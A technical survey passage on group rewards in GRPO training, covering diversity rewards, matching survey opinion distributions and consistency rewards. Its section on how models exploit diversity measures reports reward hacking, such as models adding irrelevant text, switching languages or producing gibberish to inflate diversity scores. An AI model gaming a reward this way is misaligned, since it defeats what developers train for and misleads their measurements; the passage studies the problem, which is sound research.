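Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless for per-response rewards, but it changes the objective of a diversity reward. An unusual response also makes the other responses in its group more distinct, which raises their rewards. This increases the mean that GRPO subtracts from the unusual response's reward.

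*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out the effect for groups of K rollouts. To raise the group's average reward, training should credit a response with its own expected reward plus its effect on the rewards of the others. GRPO instead credits it with

own reward − (effect on the others' rewards) / (K − 1)

so a response loses credit for helping the others. If the reward consists of quality plus a bonus for the average distance to the other responses, the bonus keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight. That is 3/7 for groups of eight, 1/3 for groups of four and zero for pairs. In a pair, both responses get the same bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it completely.

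The GAPO paper argues that its reward causes no bias because the reward does not contain the model's parameters. That is true of the reward, but the bias enters through the baseline.

Darling multiplies quality by distance, so its effect on diversity depends on how good the answers are. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer, with qualities of 1 and 0.5. The average Darling reward is highest when the policy gives each half the time. By the formula above, GRPO with eight rollouts settles at giving the better answer 72% of the time, and with four rollouts, 83%. With two rollouts, the policy gives only the better answer. A developer might well prefer 72% to 50%, but changing the number of rollouts is a poor way to set this percentage.

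When a bonus is simply added, a developer can restore the right balance by multiplying its weight by 3 for groups of four or 7/3 for groups of eight. No weight restores the balance for groups of two, or for Darling's product at any group size. The paper therefore proposes Team-GRPO, a form of leave-one-out credit that gives each rollout K times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls for rewards based on pairwise distances, but for groups of two it needs a baseline estimated from the rest of the batch.

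The experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended prompts with the reward quality × (1 + 2 × average embedding distance), a variant of Darling's. It then used NoveltyBench, a test of variety, to count how many of ten responses to each of 400 new prompts were distinct.

| Training | Distinct answers among ten | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 2.65 | 9.04 |
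| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Despite the diversity reward, GRPO left the model less varied than before training. Asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Giving diversity more weight made GRPO on pairs worse. The reward model and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, but Team-GRPO also gave more distinct answers when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged responses to 100 prompts, by 2.1 with two rollouts and 1.3 with eight.

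Group size affects the other designs too. In SetPO, each response's diversity contribution is a change in a group average, so it shrinks as the group grows. With λ fixed, the diversity term's effective weight is λ/G, so doubling the number of rollouts halves it. In the DQO paper, DQO produced no more unique four-word sequences than reward-only training with groups of two, but clearly more with groups of eight. Poly-EPO's credit is unbiased for its own objective, but that objective depends on the set size. With sets of four, ten equally likely strategies score 0.86 and a hundred score 0.99, so the reward gives little incentive to go far beyond ten.

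### Adding, multiplying or scoring the whole set

A diversity reward needs some way to prevent the model from producing nonsense, because nonsense is very diverse. The designs differ most in how they treat a response that is wrong but unusual.

Suppose six of eight rollouts solve a problem by the same method, one solves it by a different method, and one tries a third method and gets the wrong answer. The table gives their advantages. The advantages for adding use a bonus that Orney and colleagues tested, which runs from 0 for a method that every rollout uses to 1 for a method that only one uses. The advantages for SetPO assume that two responses are identical if they use the same method and unrelated otherwise. Only the signs and the order within a row matter.

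| Design | Each common correct solution | Unusual correct solution | Unusual wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying (Darling) | −0.05 | +0.66 | −0.34 |
| Adding a bonus, weight 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| Adding SetPO's contribution, λ = 1 | +0.34 | +0.49 | −2.53 |
| Scoring sets (Poly-EPO) | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

Poly-EPO makes the wrong solution more likely and the common correct solution less likely. Four copies of the common solution have an average reward of 1 and use one strategy across four responses, so they score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one copy with the wrong solution lowers the average reward to 0.75 but doubles the number of strategies, so the score rises to 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375.

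Orney and colleagues intend Poly-EPO to reward unusual failures, which they call optimistic exploration. In their example, a programmer tries dynamic programming, which scales well, but fails the first tests. A model that learned only from success would return to exhaustive search, which works only on small cases. If a bonus of weight λ is instead added to the reward, a wrong response gets a positive advantage only when its bonus exceeds the average bonus by more than p/λ, where p is the success rate. At λ = 0.5, this is impossible once the model succeeds more than half the time, but Poly-EPO can still reward unusual failures.

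But the same incentive can cost accuracy. Suppose a problem has only one correct strategy, which the policy uses with probability p, and all wrong responses share another strategy. The expected Poly-EPO score for sets of four is

0.5p − 0.25p⁴

which is highest when p is about 79%. If every wrong response uses a strategy of its own, the best success rate falls to 67%. A policy that always solves the problem would therefore lose accuracy under further training. The incentive fades if the model knows many correct strategies, because another correct response then adds as much variety as a wrong one.

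Under Darling, a wrong answer earns zero, so its advantage can never be positive. When there is one correct strategy and the wrong answers differ from it, the average Darling reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is highest when half the answers are wrong, because wrong answers make the correct ones look unusual. GRPO's distorted credit helps here because it gives wrong answers no credit for this effect, so the policy still moves toward always being correct. Correcting the credit would move the policy toward being correct only half the time. The Team-GRPO experiment on NoveltyBench used open-ended prompts, where this problem does not arise.

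When every response in a group is wrong, Darling and Poly-EPO give no signal, because all their scores are zero. SetPO and an added diversity bonus still reinforce the most unusual failure. This can help a model that is stuck on a hard problem, but nothing shows whether the unusual attempt was any closer to a solution.

Multiplying also avoids choosing a weight. Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with adding the two scores on a common scale and found little difference. Multiplying gave 5.5 distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench and adding gave 5.2, and their win rates on creative writing were nearly the same. *Creative Priming* (2026) also uses a product, but first passes quality through a gate with a threshold. Responses well below the threshold earn almost nothing, however unusual they are, and well above it, further gains in quality add little to the reward.

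### Do the trained models give more varied answers?

In the main test of Darling on open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with eight rollouts each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. They measured variety with NoveltyBench. Darling also drops the division by the standard deviation, so they tested both methods with and without that division.

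| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers among ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Darling's reward with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

More than half of Darling's gain in win rate over ordinary GRPO comes from dropping the division, a change that also improves GRPO. The gain in variety comes mainly from the diversity reward, though most of that gain appears only when the division is dropped. Darling mostly preserved the variety this model had before training, but in a 70-billion-parameter model it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while GRPO lowered it to 2.31.

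These counts of distinct answers are not fully independent of the training, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human annotations as the classifier NoveltyBench uses to measure variety. The win rates don't depend on either classifier, and neither do the results in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over four competition benchmarks, Darling raised pass@1 from GRPO's 23.4% to 26.9% and pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%.

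Darling kept its models' responses varied while assigning credit as GRPO does, but the Team-GRPO paper found that GRPO reduced variety under a similar reward. The different distance measures probably explain much of this discrepancy. In Darling, a response that means the same as all the others gets no reward. With embedding distances, a duplicate still gets its full quality score, and a typical response gets only about 40% more because the distances averaged about 0.2 in the GRPO runs.

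Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus the bonus for rare strategies. On six held-out benchmarks, Poly-EPO's advantage grew with the number of attempts, with reported pass@k improvements of up to 20%. With as few as 32 attempts, the untrained model did better than both GRPO versions.

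During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct solutions rose under Poly-EPO, stayed about level with the bonus, and began to fall under GRPO after about 200 steps. The same judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, supplied the diversity scores for training and counted the strategies, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also look more varied. Other results do not depend on the judge. Poly-EPO's responses to a problem began to differ from one another earlier in the text than GRPO's. The most common final answer across many attempts received a smaller share of the votes under Poly-EPO than under GRPO, but it was correct at least as often.

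These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of scoring whole sets. The average bonus in a group equals the number of strategies minus one, divided by seven, so the bonus and Poly-EPO both count strategies. They differ in whether they add or multiply, and in how they assign credit. The GRPO baseline also divided by response length, while Poly-EPO did not.

In two smaller tasks, where every problem has infinitely many solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. One task was to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Different pairs counted as different strategies. This rule leaves little room for error in judging, but it treats choosing x = 2 instead of x = 1 as a new strategy even though the method is nearly the same.

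SetPO's most direct evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With seven rollouts per puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with SetPO found at least two different correct answers to 415 puzzles, compared with 351 under GRPO. On those puzzles it averaged 3.5 different answers, compared with 2.3 under GRPO. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school mathematics problems. Adding SetPO to GRPO raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger baseline, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%.

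Greater diversity therefore need not reduce the quality of a single answer, and several of these models improved on both. But putting too much weight on diversity does reduce quality. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, training on the reward alone gave an average reward-model score of 5.65 for a single response, and DQO with α = 1 raised it to 5.92. With α = 2 the responses were more diverse, but the score fell to 5.42. On GSM8K, DQO raised the score for the best of ten attempts from 87.9 to 91.2, but an entropy bonus raised it to 92.6 and also produced slightly better single attempts.

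### How models exploit diversity measures

Superficial variety is often easier to produce than useful variety. Li and colleagues (2025) replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other response in the group contained. On open-ended prompts, training with this count matched Darling's win rates but gave only 3.6 distinct answers. In mathematics, the model often raised its diversity score by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and its pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's.

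Diversity measures based on meaning can fail in similar ways. When DQO used only the correctness of the final answer as its quality reward, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart without lowering the quality reward. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used a reward model that grades the whole response, even for mathematics. They acknowledge that this limits the method, since developers of reasoning models commonly use rewards based only on the final answer.

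Poly-EPO's judge puts gibberish, guesses without reasoning and endlessly repeated answers into a special category that doesn't count as a strategy. Orney and colleagues added this rule because their models sometimes learned such behaviour during training. The rule covers only the behaviour they had noticed, and they list exploitation of the judge as a remaining risk.

Occasional random errors by a judge do less harm. Suppose a classifier calls two equivalent responses different with probability a, and two different responses equivalent with probability b. If a fraction V of pairs truly differ, the measured fraction is

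a + (1 − a − b)V

As long as a + b is less than 1, this rises with V, so the errors weaken the signal without changing which policy scores as the most varied. The danger comes from errors the model can cause, for instance if changing the tone reliably makes the judge label a response as a new strategy. Training then reinforces the responses that cause the mistake.

Even an accurate judge can count differences that the user doesn't care about. In an example from the Darling experiments, a user asked for one online shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The Darling model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of explanation. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. But the user asked only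 for a shop's name, and would count three different answers.

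## Can a group reward make answers follow a population's opinions?

If a question has a short list of possible answers and the developer knows how many people choose each one, a group reward can train a model to answer in nearly the same proportions. The reward compares each answer's share of the group of responses with its share of the population. Demographic differences are harder to reproduce. A model can match the overall split on a question almost perfectly while giving Democrats and Republicans the same answers.

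### When copying a population makes sense

A model is distributionally aligned when it gives each answer about as often as a chosen human population does. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, apply this idea to survey questions, which have no correct answer, so only the match between the two distributions counts. Researchers already use language models as stand-ins for respondents, such as when testing a questionnaire before a large survey. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives another example, a Californian voter who wants to know how others in the state might vote on a ballot measure. Jo follows Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who treat distributional alignment as one of several kinds of pluralism. Other kinds include setting out the range of reasonable views in a single answer and adopting a viewpoint when a user asks for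 it.

Ordinary preference training doesn't make answers match the proportions of opinions in a population. Developers usually fit a reward model to many people's choices between pairs of responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this treats disagreement as noise around one shared judgment. In the ideal case, the reward model ranks responses by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. An answer that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that a large minority strongly prefers.

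*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores of seven open-source reward models into opinion distributions and compared them with survey answers. The overall match varied between models, but the models matched largely the same demographic groups best. Prompts that asked for a particular group's preferences did not remove these biases. The reward models date from 2023, so newer ones may differ.

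But copying a population is a poor aim for many conversations. Someone who asks whether a vaccine causes a disease wants the right answer, even if 10% of the population believes the wrong one. Asked about a car ban, a model that copies the population would give one randomly chosen opinion with no sign that others exist, and the user would learn more from an answer that sets out both sides. The model would also copy any prejudices the population has.

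These objections don't apply to survey simulation, where the purpose is to find out what people think, including their mistakes and prejudices. There is also a case for matching a population's proportions when a model has to take a side on a contested question, because a model that gives millions of users the same opinion could shift public debate in a way that can't be seen in any single answer. But the developer still has to choose the population, and a city may favour a car ban that the rest of the country opposes.

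### Models can state a distribution and still fail to sample from it

A researcher can read a model's opinion distribution by asking it to write down what percentage of people would choose each option, or by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the option letters when it answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods for 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, using three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and the answer probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. The answer probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options. The most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of the questions.

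A model's stated percentages can score well for a country even if the model knows little about it. When one model stated percentages without being told whom to represent, Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents spread their answers nearly evenly across the options, so any set of nearly equal percentages matches them well.

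The small model that gave heads far too often for a biased coin is also better at stating a distribution than at sampling from it. Arabi and colleagues found that it named the distribution and its parameters correctly in at least 90% of cases for five of six kinds of distribution. They cite Jang and colleagues (2026), who found that the gap between stating and sampling grows with every stage of training after the initial training on text, and Gu and colleagues (2026), who found the same gap in frontier models.

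One remedy is to let the model write the percentages and have a random number generator pick the answer. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method, does this by asking the model for several possible answers with their probabilities and drawing from that list. This failed for the small model because its lists were wrong. Even after pooling ten lists per question, Arabi and colleagues removed only 12% of the error. The reported gains from verbalized sampling are larger for larger models, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a large model's percentages may be good enough for many surveys. But drawing from a list only works if someone knows the question in advance. In an open conversation, opinions come up without warning, so the model's own probabilities have to be right.

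Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, helps only a little. It can't change how the model ranks the answers, so if the less popular answer has the higher probability, no temperature will reverse that. Arabi and colleagues removed only 19% of the error even when they used the best temperature for each target, which requires knowing the target.

### The witness advantage

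To change the probabilities themselves, Arabi and colleagues train with GRPO on prompts that describe a distribution and ask for one draw. They use the reward described earlier, which for an answer x with target share q(x) is

A = 2 × (q(x) − share of x among the other rollouts)

The witness advantage is named after the witness function, which measures how far one distribution exceeds another at each outcome. In a worked example, the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and a group of six rollouts contains three As, one B, one C and one invalid response.

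| | Each A | B | C | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Share among the other five | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Witness advantage | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| After subtracting the group's mean | −0.07 | +0.33 | +0.13 | −0.27 |

Exactly half the responses in the group are A, but for each A, only two of the other five rollouts are also A, so its advantage is positive. Over many groups, if the policy answers A half the time, then on average half of the other rollouts will also be A, and the average advantage of an A is zero. A single invalid response gets zero because none of the others is invalid, but two invalid responses would get −0.4 each.

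With any group of two or more responses, the average update before GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward is in the gradient descent direction for the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the policy and the target distribution.

Subtracting the mean introduces a bias, as it did for diversity rewards, because the mean depends on each rollout's answer. Arabi and colleagues show that the subtraction multiplies the intended step by (G − 1)/G and adds a push of weight 1/G towards a higher collision probability, which means less variety. With m possible answers, the best policy for the biased objective gives each answer the share

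q + (q − 1/m)/(G − 2)

as long as this isn't negative for any answer. Common answers gain and rare ones lose. With 64 rollouts, a 60% majority ends at 60.2%. With eight, a 10% minority in a yes-or-no question ends at 3.3%. With two, the observed shares cancel out entirely, and the best policy always gives the most common answer.

These are the same shares that the plug-in squared error would produce with one fewer rollout. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels the benefit of leaving each rollout out of its own count, and including it would roughly double the bias. A developer can correct the bias in groups of three or more by multiplying the share among the other rollouts by (G − 1)/(G − 2). Arabi and colleagues use groups of 64, where the total variation distance between the biased optimum and the target is at most 0.016. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between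 two lists of shares, so a 70/30 policy is 0.1 away from a 60/40 target.

### Two simpler rewards

Arabi and colleagues compared the witness advantage with two simpler rewards. They measured excess total variation, which is the distance between a sample of the model's answers and the target, minus the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. A perfect sampler therefore has an average excess of zero.

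One of the simpler rewards is the negative total variation distance between the group's answers and the target. GRPO would cancel a score shared by all of a prompt's rollouts, so the 256 rollouts for one prompt were split into four groups of 64 and the groups' scores were compared. This trains the policy to produce samples of 64 that look like the target, which can favour dropping rare answers, as other plug-in scores do. Suppose one answer has a target share of 90% and 64 rare answers divide the other 10% equally. If a policy always gives the common answer, every sample is at a distance of 0.1 from the target. If a policy has exactly the right probabilities, the average distance is 0.106, because a sample of 64 can't include the rare answers in the right proportions.

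This bias can't explain the whole failure. The share of heads in 64 tosses is a good estimate of a coin's true probability, yet the median excess on coins rose from 0.36 before training with this score to 0.44 after. Noise is a more likely cause, because all 64 rollouts in a group get the same advantage, whether their answers were too common or too rare. Averaging over overlapping subsets, as Orney and colleagues do, would reduce this noise, but the experiment didn't include it. The group score did help on kinds of distribution that were absent from training, where it removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on group size. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

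The other simple reward keeps only the sign of the witness advantage, so a rollout gets +1 if its answer is too rare among the others and −1 if it is too common. This works about as well as the full advantage when no answer is very rare. It fails for answers whose target share is below 1/(G − 1), or 1.6% with 64 rollouts. Such an answer gets +1 if no other rollout gives it and −1 if any does, regardless of its exact target. For a target of 0.1%, the average reward stays positive until the policy gives the answer about 1.1% of the time. On targets with many rare answers, the median distance ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full witness advantage.

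The sign might be enough for surveys if groups are large, because few survey options have shares below the 1.6% limit. But with eight rollouts the limit rises to 14%, and many minority opinions have shares below that.

### What the witness advantage taught the model

The training set contained 80 distributions of five kinds, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. The table gives the median excess total variation before and after training. Only the last group includes distributions with many rare answers. The table also gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The supervised method trains the model's probabilities directly on the target shares.

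| | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same kinds, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New kinds of distribution | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| IFEval | 51.2 | 28.1 | 52.8 |

Supervised training matched the familiar distributions more closely but damaged the model's other abilities. Part of the damage probably comes from how Arabi and colleagues ran it, with no penalty for moving away from the original model and a learning rate five times as high. They acknowledge that their settings contributed and that Zhang and colleagues (2024), who trained fewer parameters for fewer steps, reported little harm.

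Lower error on new kinds of distribution doesn't prove that the model learned to follow the prompt. Training on a single distribution reduced this error by 33%, while training on five kinds with the same prompt format reduced it by 24%. Some of the new test distributions happened to be similar to the single one. The model trained on that one got worse on two of the other kinds, whereas the model trained on five kinds improved on all of them.

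Rewarding variety alone made the model worse at sampling. When an entropy bonus replaced the witness advantage, the median excess on the training targets rose from 0.477 to 0.663. The bonus encourages randomness, but a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time needs less randomness than the untrained model already had.

Arabi and colleagues took their opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. Half of the 1,600 training prompts came from these surveys, and the other half described an urn of coloured balls and asked the model to draw one. The table shows the median excess total variation on test prompts.

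| Task | Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | Untrained, 8 billion parameters | Trained, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, new questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences, not in training | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, shares not stated | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the first three rows, the prompt lists the share of each answer, so a good result shows only that the model can follow stated shares, not that it knows anything about the country. The last row is closer to real survey simulation because the model has to work out the shares itself, though that row also includes urns, where it can count the balls. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, a larger drop than chance would explain.

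### Running frequencies for demographic groups

Survey simulators often have to answer as a particular person, such as a married Republican woman from the Midwest. The survey contains only one answer from that person, so there is no distribution to match for that prompt alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, deal with this by pooling respondents who share a trait. They trained Qwen3-4B on OpinionQA, a dataset of American survey answers, with about 169,000 answers to 174 questions. Each prompt contains a question and a profile of up to 12 traits, including age, party, religion and income. Their method, DVR, goes through these steps:

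1. For each question, compute how often people in each demographic group chose each answer. The groups are all respondents together and everyone who shares a single trait, such as all Republicans or all women.
2. Sample eight rollouts for each respondent and question in the batch.
3. Update a running average of the model's answers for every group the respondent belongs to. The new average is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the current frequencies.
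4. Choose one of the respondent's groups at random. Give each rollout the human frequency of its answer in that group minus the model's running frequency.
5. Add 1 if the answer matches the respondent's real answer and 0.1 if the format is correct, then compute GRPO advantages.

For ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", step 4 uses cumulative frequencies. As a result, if the model disagrees too often, "somewhat agree" earns a higher reward than "strongly disagree", even when "strongly agree" is the most underrepresented answer.

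The running averages take the place of a large group. Each batch contains only 16 respondent–question pairs, so it rarely includes two people answering the same question. However, the averages partly reflect older versions of the policy, and they also include the rollouts being scored.

### How the accuracy reward changes the target

If the reward consisted only of step 4, it would stop changing the policy once the frequencies matched for every group. The extra point for matching the respondent's real answer moves the policy away from those frequencies, because it favours the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, and nothing in the profile predicts who says which. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the two rewards would balance when the policy says yes 70% of the time, and if at least 75% of people said yes, the policy would end up always saying yes.

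Ma and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the policy currently says yes 80% of the time. For a respondent who said yes, a yes from the policy earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a no earns 0.2, apart from the format reward. For a respondent who said no, a yes earns −0.2 and a no earns 1.2. Without the division, the gap of 1.4 for the 40% who said no outweighs the gap of 0.6 for the 60% who said yes, so the policy says yes less often, as intended. The division makes the two gaps equal, and because more respondents said yes than no, the policy moves towards always saying yes.

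With two unordered answers and all eight responses valid, the reward for matching frequencies therefore has no effect after the division unless the running frequency is more than 50 percentage points off. With three or more answers, it has some effect because an under-represented wrong answer still gets a higher reward than an over-represented one. Arabi and colleagues left out the division because the size of the advantage in their method shows how far each answer is from its target.

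### A good overall fit can hide missing differences

Ma and colleagues compared DVR with the same training without the frequency reward, and with a supervised method. They also tested a simple rule that ignores the profile and answers each question in the same proportions as all respondents combined. The table shows results for new respondents on the same questions. Results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

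| Method | Matches the person's real answer | Divergence from human frequencies | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.218 |
| Supervised | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy reward only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 |

The middle column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all questions and groups. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The last column gives the correlation between the model's differences and the human ones, where a difference is a group's frequencies minus the overall frequencies. The correlation shows whether the differences go in the right direction, but not whether they are the right size.

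Using the same answer proportions for every respondent fits the human frequencies about ten times as closely as DVR does. Most groups answer most questions much as the whole population does, so the average divergence is low even when a simulator misses the few large differences. A researcher who checked only the average divergence would prefer a simulator in which Democrats and Republicans don't disagree.

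The supervised model has the same weakness, probably largely because of its training targets. Each example used the frequencies of one group, chosen at random from up to 13 that the respondent belonged to. Suppose 90% of Democrats, 30% of Republicans and 60% of every other group say yes. For a Democrat with a full profile, the average target is (90 + 12 × 60)/13, or 62%, and for a Republican it is 58%. The 60-point difference between the parties shrinks to less than five points, which sampling noise can easily hide. DVR's frequency reward doesn't average the targets, because it keeps adjusting the model until its answers for Democrats as a group are 90% yes.

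Compared with the accuracy reward alone, DVR lowered the divergence from 0.103 to 0.088 and raised the correlation from 0.310 to 0.328 on 65 questions from a survey that wasn't in the training data. It matched individual answers slightly less often (53.1% vs. 53.5%). Divergence and correlation improved in all three pairs of runs, but the improvements are modest and come from one model and one dataset.

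### Routes without a group reward

Suh and colleagues (2025) use supervised training to match a model's probabilities for the answer options to survey frequencies, which requires no rollouts. Ma and colleagues adapted this method for their comparison. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the human answers. On new questions, the average distance fell from 0.22 before this training to 0.13 after it. Using one temperature for all questions gave a distance of 0.17, and using the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but finding the best temperatures requires the human answers.

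The supervised method requires the probability of every possible answer. These probabilities are easy to compute when the model immediately answers with a single letter, but impractical to compute when it reasons first. A group reward avoids this problem by counting final answers. Supervised training can also have side effects. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative writing.

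Instead of using survey frequencies as the supervised target, a developer can train on each respondent's own answer, maximising its log-probability given the respondent's profile. The best policy then gives each answer in proportion to how often people with that profile chose it, for the same reason that the logarithm produced a 60/40 split when the correct answer varied between respondents. This would preserve the differences between Democrats and Republicans that random group targets blur. But few people share a full profile, so the result depends on how the model generalises from similar people.

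Ma and colleagues also mention group distributional preference optimization (Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trains on people's preferences between responses and accounts for how those preferences are distributed within a group.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model offers another route, and it uses only per-response rewards. Because the best policy in standard RLHF scales each reference probability by exp(r/β), the developer can choose the reward

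r = β log(q / π_ref)

where q is the target share of the response's answer and π_ref is the reference model's probability of that answer. The reference probabilities cancel, and the best policy gives each answer exactly its target share. Suppose the reference model says yes 90% of the time, the target is 60%, and β is 0.04. A yes then earns −0.016 and a no +0.055, whatever the other responses are. Reward alone would make the policy always say no, but the penalty stops it at 40%.

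This works even if the model reasons before answering, because the developer can estimate π_ref by sampling from the reference model. Errors in the estimate change how often the policy gives each answer. If the true probability of "no" is 10% and the estimate is 8%, the policy will answer "no" 46% of the time instead of 40%. Answers that the reference model almost never gives are a bigger problem, because training may never sample them and so never reinforce them.

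The method also requires the penalty and advantage estimates used in standard RLHF. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the policy answer "no" about 99.9% of the time, as calculated from Vojnovic and Yun's equation.

### Combinations of traits, linked answers and free text

A model can match the opinions of every group defined by a single trait and still be wrong about people with a particular combination of traits. For example, a population might have equal numbers of young city dwellers, old city dwellers, young country dwellers and old country dwellers. If support for a car ban is 90% among young city dwellers and old country dwellers but 10% in the other two groups, it is 50% among the young, the old, city dwellers and country dwellers. A model that says yes half the time for everyone matches all four of these averages but is off by 40 percentage points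 for every combination of age and location. Ma and colleagues use single traits because the survey has too few people with any given combination.

Correlations between answers to different questions are also missing. Suppose half the population supports a car ban, and the same people support higher parking fees. If the model answers the two questions in separate prompts and the profile doesn't reveal which side a person is on, only 25% of simulated people will support both, instead of 50%. The frequencies for each question are still right, so a reward computed on one question at a time doesn't penalize the error. The developer would have to have the model answer both questions in one response and score the pairs of answers.

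Free text has no fixed list of answers to count. Even the short answers in *Family Feud*, where players name, for example, something people read besides books, are difficult to match. Jo found that after supervised training, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's still averaged 0.67 on new questions. For about 20% of those questions, the model gave none of the answers that people gave.

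Arabi and colleagues suggest extending the witness advantage to free text by replacing exact matches with degrees of similarity. A response would then earn twice the difference between its average similarity to human examples and its average similarity to the other rollouts. They haven't tested this, and the result would depend on the measure of similarity. If the measure scores a polite objection to the car ban and an abusive one as nearly the same, a model could write far too many abusive ones and lose almost no reward.

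## Can group rewards make a model consistent and even-handed across prompts?

A group reward can make a model treat two prompts more alike only if it compares responses to both. Rewarding agreement between answers also pushes the model toward a single answer. Rewards that equalise average scores train the model to answer both prompts equally well, but its advice can still differ between them.

### What a single prompt cannot show

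Suppose a man and a woman ask a model for the same savings advice. Four responses to the man score 9, 8, 8 and 7, and four responses to the woman score 6, 5, 5 and 4. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, 8 for the man and 5 for the woman, which leaves 1, 0, 0 and −1 in both cases, so the three-point gap between the groups has no effect on training.

Keeping the raw rewards wouldn't help, because expected reward adds up the averages for all prompts, and the total is 13 whether the two averages are 8 and 5 or both are 6.5. To penalise the gap, the algorithm has to use both averages together. DVR pooled answers across prompts by demographic group, but it compared the pooled answers with survey data rather than with each other.

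### Rewards for matching the majority

The simplest agreement reward uses only one prompt. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model trains on questions without known answers. The algorithm treats the group's most common answer as correct and rewards every rollout that matches it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) explains that such rewards assume a correct answer is more likely to recur than an invented one.

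Rewarding agreement with the majority reinforces an error when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In a group of three, a correct rollout is in the majority if at least one of the other two is also correct, which happens 64% of the time. A wrong rollout is in the majority 84% of the time. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common, and so even more likely to be in the majority in the next group. If the model had started at 60% correct, the same process would have led it to give the correct answer every time.

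In this idealised case, training moves the model's single-attempt accuracy up or down to that of a majority vote by the original model. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on seven of ten questions and 40% of the time on the other three. Training raises its average accuracy from 54% to 70%, but lowers its pass@8 from 99% to 70% because the model no longer gives the correct answer to those three questions.

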